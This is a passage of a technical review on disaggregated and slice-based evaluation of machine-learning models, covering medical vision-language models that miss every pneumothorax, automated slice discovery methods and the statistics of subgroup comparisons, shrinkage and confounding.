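HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 pneumothoraces. The 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate ends below 1%, so bad luck can't explain the result. The models' written explanations contained no sign of these misses, and often described healthy-looking lungs in precise anatomical language with no stated doubt.

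The paper's title overstates how well the average hid this failure. Accuracies of 53.4% and 51.8% are barely better than guessing, so a careful reader would already have distrusted both models. But a better model's average could easily hide a similar failure. If a model answered 90% of the questions on the other six findings correctly and always answered "no" on pneumothorax, its overall accuracy would be (6 × 90 + 50)/7 ≈ 84%.

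The average was more misleading about MedGemma, which had the highest accuracy but found far fewer pneumothoraces than Lingshu. It found 94.7% of atelectasis cases but also reported atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays that didn't show it. A breakdown by finding therefore has to include false alarms as well as missed cases.

Breaking the results down by the usual demographic groups would not have revealed any of this. Kale and Bajwa found no significant differences by sex or age after correcting for multiple comparisons. A model that misses every pneumothorax has the same miss rate for men and women, so it could pass a fairness audit.

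### Varying the prompt, the image and the model size

A score of zero might result from the wording of the question or the size of the image. Kale and Bajwa therefore combined slicing with a sensitivity analysis of the pneumothorax results.

They began with four prompts: the original, a bare question, one that required a one-word answer and one that asked the model to act as a clinician. Qwen2.5-VL found no pneumothorax in 1,728 attempts across the four prompts. HuatuoGPT-Vision found 6.2% of cases when it had to answer in one word, so its score of zero depended on the prompt. But it also raised more false alarms, and its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance) stayed between 0.500 and 0.512 with all four prompts.

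The one-word prompt also shows why a sensitivity analysis should include results for each slice. It raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's detection of nodules from 0.2% to 79.2%, but false alarms rose by almost as much, so balanced accuracy hardly changed. Someone who tracked only balanced accuracy would have concluded that the prompt made little difference, even though the model went from almost never reporting a nodule to usually reporting one.

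Qwen2.5-VL found none of 100 pneumothoraces, whether the X-rays were 512 pixels across or the original 1,024, so its failure wasn't due to shrinking the images, which might erase the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. Other diseases in the same image didn't explain the result either. In the 210 X-rays where pneumothorax was the only labelled finding, both models still found none, while Lingshu found 60%. The same two models could answer "yes" to other questions, since they correctly identified the images as chest X-rays every time.

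Model size mattered much more for MedGemma than for Qwen2.5-VL. MedGemma's detection rate rose from 37.7% with 4 billion parameters to 56.5% with 27 billion. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 cases, and the 72-billion-parameter version found only 19, though it detected 63% of enlarged hearts. Lingshu, which like HuatuoGPT-Vision is a medical version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, found two-thirds of the cases, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

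Most of these checks changed one setting at a time, which can miss interactions between settings. For example, Kale and Bajwa don't report testing the 72-billion-parameter model with the one-word prompt. They also tested none of the leading commercial models, so the results provide little evidence about those.

### Repeating the test on a second dataset

Another weakness of ChestX-ray14 is that software extracted its labels from written reports. Some X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show a lung that has already recovered, with only the drain still visible, so a model that answers "no" may be right. Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, again using 432 positive and 432 negative X-rays.

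HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL again found no pneumothoraces, even among the 144 largest. Overall, Lingshu found 86.1% and MedGemma 47.0%. MedGemma's rate rose from 39.6% for the smallest third to 54.9% for the largest, as expected if small pneumothoraces are harder to see. Kale and Bajwa also repeated the prompt and resolution checks on this dataset and got much the same results.

The replication makes labelling errors an unlikely explanation, but it's weaker evidence about new patients. Kale and Bajwa call SIIM-ACR an independent dataset, although its X-rays came from the same US National Institutes of Health collection as ChestX-ray14. SIIM-ACR added radiologists' outlines but no X-rays from another hospital.

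Kale and Bajwa also tested whether the models represent pneumothorax internally. A simple classifier trained on each model's last layer could separate positive from negative X-rays in SIIM-ACR, with an AUC of 0.716 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. They conclude that the models represent the finding but suppress it in their answers. The evidence is mixed, because on ChestX-ray14 the AUC for Qwen2.5-VL was only 0.545, and it fell below 0.5 for both models when the positive cases included only the 92 without a visible drain. Patients in SIIM-ACR may have drains too, so the classifier might partly be detecting the treatment there as well.

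Qwen2.5-VL's own answers gave only a weak signal of pneumothorax. Ranking the ChestX-ray14 images by how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" gave an AUC of 0.586. Lowering the threshold for answering "yes" would let it find some pneumothoraces, but would raise nearly as many false alarms.

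## How are failing slices found when nobody has labelled them?

The breakdowns by type of fracture and by chest drain were possible only because a radiologist had labelled the test images. Slice discovery searches for failing groups automatically, without such labels. But its methods often choose groups partly because the model made errors on them, so the model can appear to perform poorly on a discovered group even if it has no particular weakness there.

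### The formal problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the problem as follows. Each case has an input X, such as an X-ray, and a correct label Y. It also has hidden yes-or-no variables S₁ to S_k, which record the slices it belongs to. The model underperforms on slice j if

average score when S_j = 1 < average score when S_j = 0, minus ε

where the score could be accuracy and ε is the smallest gap that matters. A slice discovery method receives the model, the inputs and the labels, but not the slices. It returns a set of slicing functions ψ, each of which marks every case as in or out. The method succeeds if, for every true slice u, at least one function v satisfies

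P(S_u = 1 | ψ_v = 1) > β

With β = 0.8, more than 80% of the cases the function marks must belong to the true slice, but the function doesn't have to find the whole slice. If 500 X-rays show a collapsed lung without a drain, a function that marks only ten of them would count as a success, even if the model did unusually badly on those ten.

### Searching recorded attributes

For data in tables, a slice can be a combination of recorded attributes, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a program called Slice Finder that searches these combinations. It compares the average loss L in a slice S with the average loss in all the other cases, S′, using an effect size:

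φ = √2 × (L_S − L_S′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′)

Here σ² is the variance of the individual losses, so an effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. A slice counts as a problem if its effect size exceeds a chosen threshold and the difference is statistically significant.

One example is a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69.

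| Slice | People | Loss | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Professionals have a higher loss than men but a smaller effect size, because Slice Finder compares each group with everyone outside it. The loss is 0.22 for women and about 0.33 for people who are not professionals.

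The number of possible slices grows quickly as conditions are combined. Ten attributes with five values each give 50 slices with one condition, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three. Slice Finder therefore starts with single conditions and prefers simple, large slices. It also limits false discoveries.

A slice such as "people with a doctorate" is easy to check because the same kind of people can be picked out in new data. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) proposes this check for models that predict clinical risk. A decision tree finds the groups, and researchers then re-estimate each group's performance gap in independent data. But neither method can find a slice that depends on something nobody recorded, such as whether a patient had a chest drain.

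### Clustering images

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues propose, works on images and other data without attributes. It has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate model, such as CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP does the same for text, and places an image close to phrases that describe it.
2. **Slice.** A clustering algorithm groups cases with similar embeddings, labels and predictions.
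3. **Describe.** For each group, Domino averages the embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class and looks for the phrase that best matches the remainder.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats each case i as coming from one of several groups j. It chooses the groups to maximise

Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) × P(z_i | j) × P(y_i | j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

where z_i is the embedding, y_i the correct label and ŷ_i the model's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count.

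For example, suppose two groups have the same size and the same mix of labels, but 20% of the predictions in group 1 are positive and 80% in group 2 are. The embedding of a new X-ray is three times as likely in group 1 as in group 2. If γ is 0, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of group 1. If γ is 1 and the model makes a positive prediction, the odds become 3 × 0.2 to 1 × 0.8, or 0.6 to 0.8, and the X-ray goes into group 2. With a negative prediction, the same X-ray would have gone into group 1.

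To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 problems in which they knew the failing slice. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had unreliable labels, and some lacked a misleading feature that the model had learned to rely on. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A simple baseline that sorts cases into true and false positives and negatives did better than Domino on the slices that lacked a misleading feature. This makes sense, because if a model relies on chest drains, most of the patients it misses will be those without one.

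### Slices that a person proposes

A developer who already suspects a failure needs a way to collect the relevant cases. Suppose a filter for toxic comments seems to flag harmless comments about Muslims. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. In semantic slicing, the developer names the topic and a language model decides whether each comment belongs to it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this called SemSlicer. GPT-4 helps write the prompt, and a smaller, cheaper model labels the data.

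They tested it on 26 slices with known members. The average F1 score was 75.9% when a person helped edit the prompts. The average was only 59.2% on a set of online comments in which each slice made up less than 3% of the data. They estimated that labelling 6,000 comments for one slice would cost $0.26 to $9.56, compared with $432 for human workers.

Imperfect labels can still reveal a failing slice. If a model is 60% accurate on a slice and 80% accurate elsewhere, and half of the cases labelled as in the slice don't belong there, the slice's measured accuracy will be 70%, still below the 80% elsewhere. SemSlicer's labels identified all seven slices on which the models did significantly worse, with one false alarm. Newer language models would probably label more accurately, but semantic slicing can still only test slices that somebody has thought of.

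### From a group of images to a concept

A cluster of photographs is useful only if people can work out what the photographs have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this for a model that detects objects such as giraffes, trains and broccoli. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and, for each group, described where the model seemed to fail. The groups came from Domino, from another clustering method called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the model's errors. Three students saw each of the 60 groups, which gave 180 descriptions.

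Johnson and colleagues then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the same object in general. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 descriptions. The share of descriptions that were correct was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The matching photographs seem to have come from the same pool that the algorithms had searched, so some may have been in the discovered groups. The success rates on new photographs could therefore be lower.

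Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two clustering methods. All three students gave the same description for only a quarter of the discovered groups, such as one that showed broccoli on pizza.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the errors within a concept. Suppose a model finds 80% of all giraffes and 80% of the 200 giraffes that stand behind trees, so it misses 40 of those 200. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors could return 20 photographs of giraffes behind trees, including 18 that the model missed. A user would see an accuracy of 10% and conclude that trees confuse the model, although it does just as well with trees as without them.

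*CB-SLICE* (2026) goes further in this direction by building its groups only from misclassified images. This seems to help it recover known failures, but it also means that the accuracy within every group is zero. *GH-ESD* (2025) instead starts with a hypothesis and measures whether errors become more common as images match it more closely. Because it includes images the model got right, it should avoid misleading results like the giraffe example.

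### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

The same problem affects *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), which recommends slice discovery for monitoring medical AI. Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then applied a version of Domino that clusters images by their CLIP embeddings and the model's predictions, but not the correct labels. They fitted 15 groups on one part of the data and sorted the 22,281 test images into them.

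Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups (the upper figure is 0.90 in the paper's abstract). For groups defined by recorded attributes, such as age, sex, race and the angle of the X-ray, it ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that slice discovery reveals gaps that the usual subgroup analysis misses.

The worst group shows why this doesn't follow. In that group, the model had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, so it flagged about 98% of the X-rays, whether or not the heart was enlarged. The group was essentially a collection of positive predictions, and its accuracy of 0.61 was roughly the share of them that were right.

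The model's overall results show what accuracy to expect from any such collection. An accuracy of 0.87, a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.94 together imply that about 15% of the test images showed an enlarged heart. For every 1,000 X-rays, that gives approximately:

| Model's prediction | Enlarged heart | No enlarged heart | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 70 | 51 | 70/121 = 0.58 |
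| Negative | 80 | 799 | 799/879 = 0.91 |

Splitting the test set by the model's answer, without looking at the images, therefore gives two groups with accuracies of 0.58 and 0.91. Accuracies across the 15 discovered groups span about the same range.

Bissoto and colleagues point out that sensitivity and AUC also varied between groups, and that neither depends on how common the disease is. But both depend on which predictions a group contains. A group made up only of positive predictions has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, whoever the patients are. Its AUC also tends to be lower, because cases that all have high scores are harder to rank. If the scores for X-rays with and without an enlarged heart followed two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the model's overall AUC of 0.86, the AUC among positive predictions alone would be about 0.69. The AUC in the worst group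 was 0.67, with a margin of 0.03.

The worst group thus looks like an ordinary sample of the model's positive predictions, which would also explain why Bissoto and colleagues found no recorded attribute that accounted for it. With embeddings from a medical version of CLIP, the worst group again had an accuracy of 0.61 and consisted mostly of positive predictions.

The second-worst group, with an accuracy of 0.76, contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that group, then tested it on pacemaker cases from a set of 200 images that others had labelled. Balanced accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, a gain that could be due to chance in such a small sample. The original 70.0% was the same as the model's balanced accuracy on the whole test set, so by that measure patients with pacemakers were not a failing slice, even though the group containing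 many of them had low accuracy.

The other groups may still be meaningful. In a separate test, the researchers added artificial lines and hospital tags to X-rays, and the method correctly separated those images. A doctor can also benefit from knowing that a positive prediction is right only about 60% of the time, though that figure can be calculated without clustering.

### Finding a slice and testing it separately

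Using the same data to choose a question and to answer it is called double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics, explains that standard tests then lose their guarantees. The usual remedy is to choose the question using one part of the data and test it on another. Bissoto and colleagues split their data, but they used each test image's prediction both to help assign the image to a group and to score the model within that group.

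*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) describes a closely related failure. If researchers cluster one half of their data, assign the other half to those clusters and test whether the clusters differ, the test is still invalid because it uses the same measurements that determined the assignment. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) notes that a slice defined by a model's errors remains a biased selection even when different annotators supply new labels for the evaluation.

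A sound procedure has three steps:

1. Search one part of the data for groups with many errors, using the predictions and labels freely.
2. Turn each group into a rule that doesn't refer to the model's predictions or errors, such as "giraffes behind trees".
3. Find every case in fresh data that fits the rule, including those the model gets right, and measure the gap there.

In the giraffe example, the third step would give an accuracy of about 80% and the apparent failure would disappear. Semantic slicing can help collect the matching cases. Small groups remain a problem. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) found that results for groups with fewer than 50 training examples were very unstable, even with separate test data.

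Slices can also be found without using the model's predictions. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contain, then compared these groups with random groups of the same sizes and the same mix of healthy and diseased cases. The AUC varied consistently more between the groups based on detail, sometimes almost twice as much, so the model's performance does seem to be related to image detail. However, the images came from four collections, and different hospitals' equipment may produce different levels of detail, so some of the variation could reflect differences between hospitals.

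A similar control would suit the study of enlarged hearts. Comparing the discovered groups with random groups that have the same number of positive predictions would show how much of the gap comes from the predictions alone.

### Slices of language-model benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models mix questions that require different skills, usually without labelling the skills. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each of 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks and name the skill used in each step. This gave 278 skills with at least 100 questions each. Three leading models of the time had overall accuracies within 0.4% of one another, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional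 law.

These slices depend on the questions and not on the tested models' answers, so they avoid the circularity in the X-ray study. Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether the differences carried over to other questions. They sent each question to whichever model had done best at the relevant skills on all the other questions, and overall accuracy rose by about 3%. That gain depends on differences between the models, so it is better evidence than the strong correlation they found between accuracies on the same skills in different benchmarks. The correlation may mostly show that some skills are hard for every model.

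*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges skills in a hierarchy. A language model describes the ability that each question tests, and a clustering algorithm divides the questions into broad groups, then into narrower ones. The method reports a group as a weakness if accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold both in the group and in all its sufficiently large subgroups. So if a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, the method should report abstract algebra rather than algebra in general. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that required trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

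Zeng and colleagues checked these weaknesses on separate questions, which they grouped by the ability tested rather than by the model's answer. Accuracy generally stayed below the threshold. Extra training data aimed at the weaknesses improved a small model's score on MATH 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general.

A low score can also point to a fault in the test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found a group of requests on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

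EvalTree groups questions by meaning alone, so a group may mix questions that are easy for a model with ones that are hard for it. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the models' results to choose between groupings. A language model reads the questions and reference answers, but not the tested models' responses, and proposes several ways to divide the questions. The method then keeps the division that best separates easy questions from hard ones and brings out differences between models. Chen and colleagues built the groups on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half.

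A comparison of TIDE with EvalTree covered five models and four benchmarks. In 19 of the 20 combinations, TIDE's weak groups were further below the model's average accuracy on held-out questions than EvalTree's were. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, accuracy in TIDE's groups was 20 to 33 points below average. On MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, the difference was less than 6 points for four of the five models, so TIDE doesn't always find a serious weakness.

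The paper's comparisons between individual models need more caution. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% on contract law and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%, but those percentages could come from as few as nine questions, with Claude answering seven correctly and GPT-5.4 eight.

Other models' errors can even define the groups. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, grouped 2,664 tasks by which of 18 models passed or failed them, leaving out one model at a time. The groups predicted failures with an AUC of 0.88. The omitted model's mistakes can't influence the groups, but placing a new task in a group would presumably require running the other models on it.

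## When is a difference between subgroups real, and what does it mean?

Suppose a model is 90% accurate for men and 80% accurate for women. The gap may be due to chance, particularly if the test set contains few women. It may also be real but have a cause other than sex, such as the women's cases being harder.

### How many cases a comparison needs

For an accuracy of about 90% measured on 25 cases, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/25), or 12 points either way. The top of that range is 102%, which is impossible, so *meval* uses Wilson intervals, which stay between 0 and 100%. For 23 correct answers out of 25, the Wilson interval runs from 75% to 98%.

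Comparing two groups takes far more cases, because both figures are uncertain. The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the 0.05 significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Telling 90% from 85% takes about 680 cases per group, and telling 90% from 80% takes about 200. With only 25 cases per group, the power to detect the five-point difference is about 8%. A gap would also have to reach about 18 points to be significant, so any significant result would be more than three times too large.

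These figures assume that the cases are independent. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) analysed the errors of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 audio clips. When they treated every clip as a separate case, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001). But the clips came from only 105 speakers. When they averaged each speaker's clips and compared speakers, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, though the separate effects of race and gender remained.

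Comparing many subgroups makes false alarms likely, as testing 19 transformer modifications did. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if there are no real differences. A Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons raises the number of cases needed per group in the first example from 680 to about 1,300.

### Aspirin and star signs

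The classic warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial in which about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks took either aspirin or a placebo for a month. Aspirin clearly reduced deaths. As Peto (2011) recounts in *Current misconception 3*, the researchers then divided the patients by star sign and grouped together the signs with the least promising results:

| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
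| --- | --- | --- |
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| Everyone | 804 (9.4%) | 1,016 (11.8%) |

Aspirin seemed to be useless for Libras and Geminis and to halve deaths among Capricorns. A significance test would not have exposed the mistake of believing these results. If about equal numbers of patients with each sign took aspirin and placebo, comparing aspirin's effect in Libras and Geminis with its effect in the other ten signs gives a p-value below 0.02. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12, and the researchers deliberately chose the two in which aspirin appeared to work worst after seeing the results.

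Regulators have acted on similar evidence. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial that suggested aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Only 179 of the 585 patients were women. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this use only in men, and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

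Peto offers three partial remedies. Researchers can specify one subgroup comparison and its expected direction in advance. They can look at a related outcome, such as cancer recurrence, that gives clearer results than deaths. Or they can treat the overall result as a better guide to each subgroup than the subgroup's own figures. This last remedy is sensible for star signs but riskier for machine-learning models, whose accuracy can differ greatly between groups, as the error rates for darker-skinned women showed.

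### Groups too small to audit

In medical data, many subgroups are too small for a reliable comparison. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) used about 50,000 test patients to compare two models that predict deaths in intensive care. Only 57 of 156 subgroups had adequate statistical power. Power was adequate for 75% of subgroups based on one attribute, such as age, 31% of those based on two, and none of those based on three.

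Power here means the ability to detect a gap between the two models within a subgroup. Comparing one subgroup with another would usually take more patients, because two models tested on the same patients share much of the same chance variation. Power also depends on the number of deaths. A group of 4,106 patients under 40 with no other recorded illness lacked power, while a group of 3,386 heart patients had enough, presumably because few of the younger patients died.

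Small subgroups can produce false alarms as well as missed failures. Adu Bonsu simulated subgroups of 25 patients in which the two models were equally good, and the test still indicated a gap 61% of the time. The test uses an approximation that works properly only in groups of roughly 200 patients or more.

Some groups are too small for any result to show a statistically significant disadvantage. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate this "resolution limit" for systems that accept or reject people in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system rejects half of people overall, a group of ten shows a significant disadvantage only if at least nine are rejected. If it rejects 90% overall, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. If the group faced the same 90% rejection rate as everyone else, the chance of all 35 being rejected would be 0.9^35,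 or 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off for a difference in one direction. An auditor can calculate these limits before looking at any results.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Combining attributes makes groups small very quickly. In a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients used by Herlihy and colleagues, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only six were Hispanic women over 80. Auditors often leave out such groups or merge them into a category called "other". Another option is to improve the estimate for a small group by using data from the rest, a method known as shrinkage:

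estimate = μ + w(Z − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here Z is the group's measured score, n is its number of cases, and μ is the average across groups. The variance of individual results is σ², and τ² is the variance of the groups' true scores. Suppose the average accuracy is 90%, so σ is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 points, and the groups' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points. A group that scores 80% then gets one of these estimates, depending on its size:

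| Cases in the group | Weight on its own score (w) | Shrunken estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 85% |
| 400 | 0.8 | 82% |

Herlihy and colleagues propose structured regression, which predicts each group's score from its attributes instead of pulling every group towards one average. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. The regression can also use facts such as the group's average number of earlier hospital stays. A separate term for each combination of attributes lets a group's estimate depart from the general pattern.

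A penalty on the size of the coefficients controls how much the groups can differ. With no penalty, the method returns each group's raw score, and with a very large penalty it gives every group the same score. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by testing different penalties on held-out data.

They tested this by drawing samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions and treating the figures for the full dataset as the truth. Structured regression was much more accurate than raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Simple shrinkage was nearly as accurate but had no standard procedure for calculating intervals.

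In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) add data from other organisations that use the same model. Each organisation needs to share only summary figures, such as group averages and sizes. In one test, they trained a model on census data from California to predict income, then estimated its error rate by race, sex and age in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, SureMap's estimates typically had half the error of raw scores, though they were worse in two of the 50. For a speech-recognition model, the error in the estimates fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

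Shrinkage may also help predict the results of a new study. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from pairs of identical drug trials that shrunken estimates can predict better than standard ones.

### What shrinkage can hide

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average by pulling unusual groups towards the others, so it can hide a group that really is unusual. Suppose the model in the example gets only 15 of 25 cases right in one group, or 60%. The shrunken estimate is 90 + 0.2 × (60 − 90) = 84%, which looks like a minor weakness. But if the true accuracy were 90%, the chance of 15 or fewer correct answers would be less than 1 in 10,000. The formula assumes that true accuracies are mostly within a few points of the average, and a group on which the model fails badly breaks that assumption.

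Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is. They advise readers to check the confidence intervals, but these can also mislead. In a simulation of school test results, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that the 95% intervals from one common shrinkage method contained the true value only 72% of the time. Publishing the raw score and the number of cases next to the shrunken estimate is therefore safer.

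Finding no gap between groups does not show that they are equal. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in how often the hospital model missed patients who later had to return, but the intervals were so wide that the researchers concluded only that their sample was too small.

### Gaps that come from the mix of cases

A gap can be far too large to be chance and still have little to do with the attribute that defines the groups. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 fractures in men and 1,000 in women, and a detector finds these numbers:

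| Type of fracture | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displaced | 760 of 800 (95%) | 388 of 400 (97%) |
| Subtle | 120 of 200 (60%) | 390 of 600 (65%) |
| All | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 778 of 1,000 (78%) |

The detector does better for women on both types of fracture but worse for women overall, because 60% of the women's fractures are subtle, compared with 20% of the men's. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A difference in case mix can also create an overall gap when the detector does equally well for both sexes on each type of fracture. If it found 60% of subtle fractures and 95% of the others in both sexes, it would find 88% of the men's fractures and 74% of the women's.

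Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, adjust for such differences by reweighting the whole population to match each group's mix of cases, then comparing the group with the result. In the example, the detector finds 95.7% of all displaced fractures and 63.75% of all subtle ones. The women's mix is 40% displaced and 60% subtle, so the reweighted rate is 0.4 × 95.7 + 0.6 × 63.75 = 76.5%. The detector finds 77.8% of the women's fractures, which is 1.3 points above the reweighted rate but 5.1 points below the unadjusted rate for everyone, 82.9%.

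### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

Researchers had repeatedly found that models detect some lung conditions better in one sex than in the other, even with equal numbers of men and women in the training data. *Slicing Through Bias* traced much of the gap for pneumothorax to chest drains. An earlier study had already dismissed another suggested cause, the shadows that breast tissue casts on X-rays.

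In CheXpert, about half of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, among both men and women. Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. The models gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays that showed a drain, so this difference would tend to cause more false alarms among men. Balancing the drains raised the p-value for the gap in AUC between men and women from below 0.001 to above 0.1.

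The lack of a significant gap after balancing doesn't prove that drains explain all of the original gap. The comparison used ten random splits of the same dataset, which are not ten independent samples of patients, and the best and worst slices also differed in which other diseases the patients had. Still, the models' higher confidence on images with drains makes the explanation convincing.

Subtle fractures are hard for anyone to see, whereas relying on drains is a flaw in the model. In each case, the gap between subgroups disappears after adjusting for the fractures or the drains, so the adjustment alone can't show whether a flaw in the model caused the gap.

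### Metrics that change with prevalence

Some metrics differ between groups merely because a disease is more common in one of them. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disease | 500 | 100 |
| Cases found | 400 | 80 |
| False alarms | 25 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| Precision (share of positive predictions that are right) | 94% | 64% |
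| F1 score | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The model recognises the disease equally well in both groups, but its accuracy is higher in group B and its precision and F1 score are higher in group A. The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on prevalence. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't change with prevalence alone. In a test of a skin-cancer model, *meval* found significant differences in accuracy between subgroups but none in AUC, so the differences in accuracy probably came mostly from prevalence.

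A group's size can also distort a metric. The expected calibration error measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and it tends to be higher in smaller samples. A model that is equally well calibrated for every group can therefore appear worse calibrated for a minority group.

### A dispute over missed disease

The meaning of a gap between subgroups may remain unclear even with a metric that doesn't depend on prevalence. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three collections of chest X-rays. The models classified sick patients as healthy more often in groups that have historically had worse access to care. Published objections to this finding include *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen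 and Liu, 2022) and *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022). The second paper describes several ways the data could have produced the gap.

One explanation is that the groups differ in age and health. In CheXpert, 7–9% of the X-rays of White, Asian and Black women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 14–21% for women under 40. A model that learns this pattern may give younger patients higher scores for being healthy. If the same threshold is used for everyone, it will miss more disease among the young. *meval* reproduced the gap between racial groups on another dataset but found no significant difference in AUC, which fits this account. The models ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the shared threshold produced a different balance between missed disease and false alarms in each.

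A more serious possibility is that the labels are wrong. Suppose 100 patients in a poorly served group have a disease, but doctors recorded 20 of them as healthy. A model that correctly flags all 100 will appear to raise 20 false alarms, while a model that copies the doctors' mistakes will get a perfect score. A fair model can therefore show a gap between groups when an unfair one doesn't. Reweighting the test set can't fix this, because the correct labels are missing. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that the data would need new labels.

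### Unequal results from the best possible model

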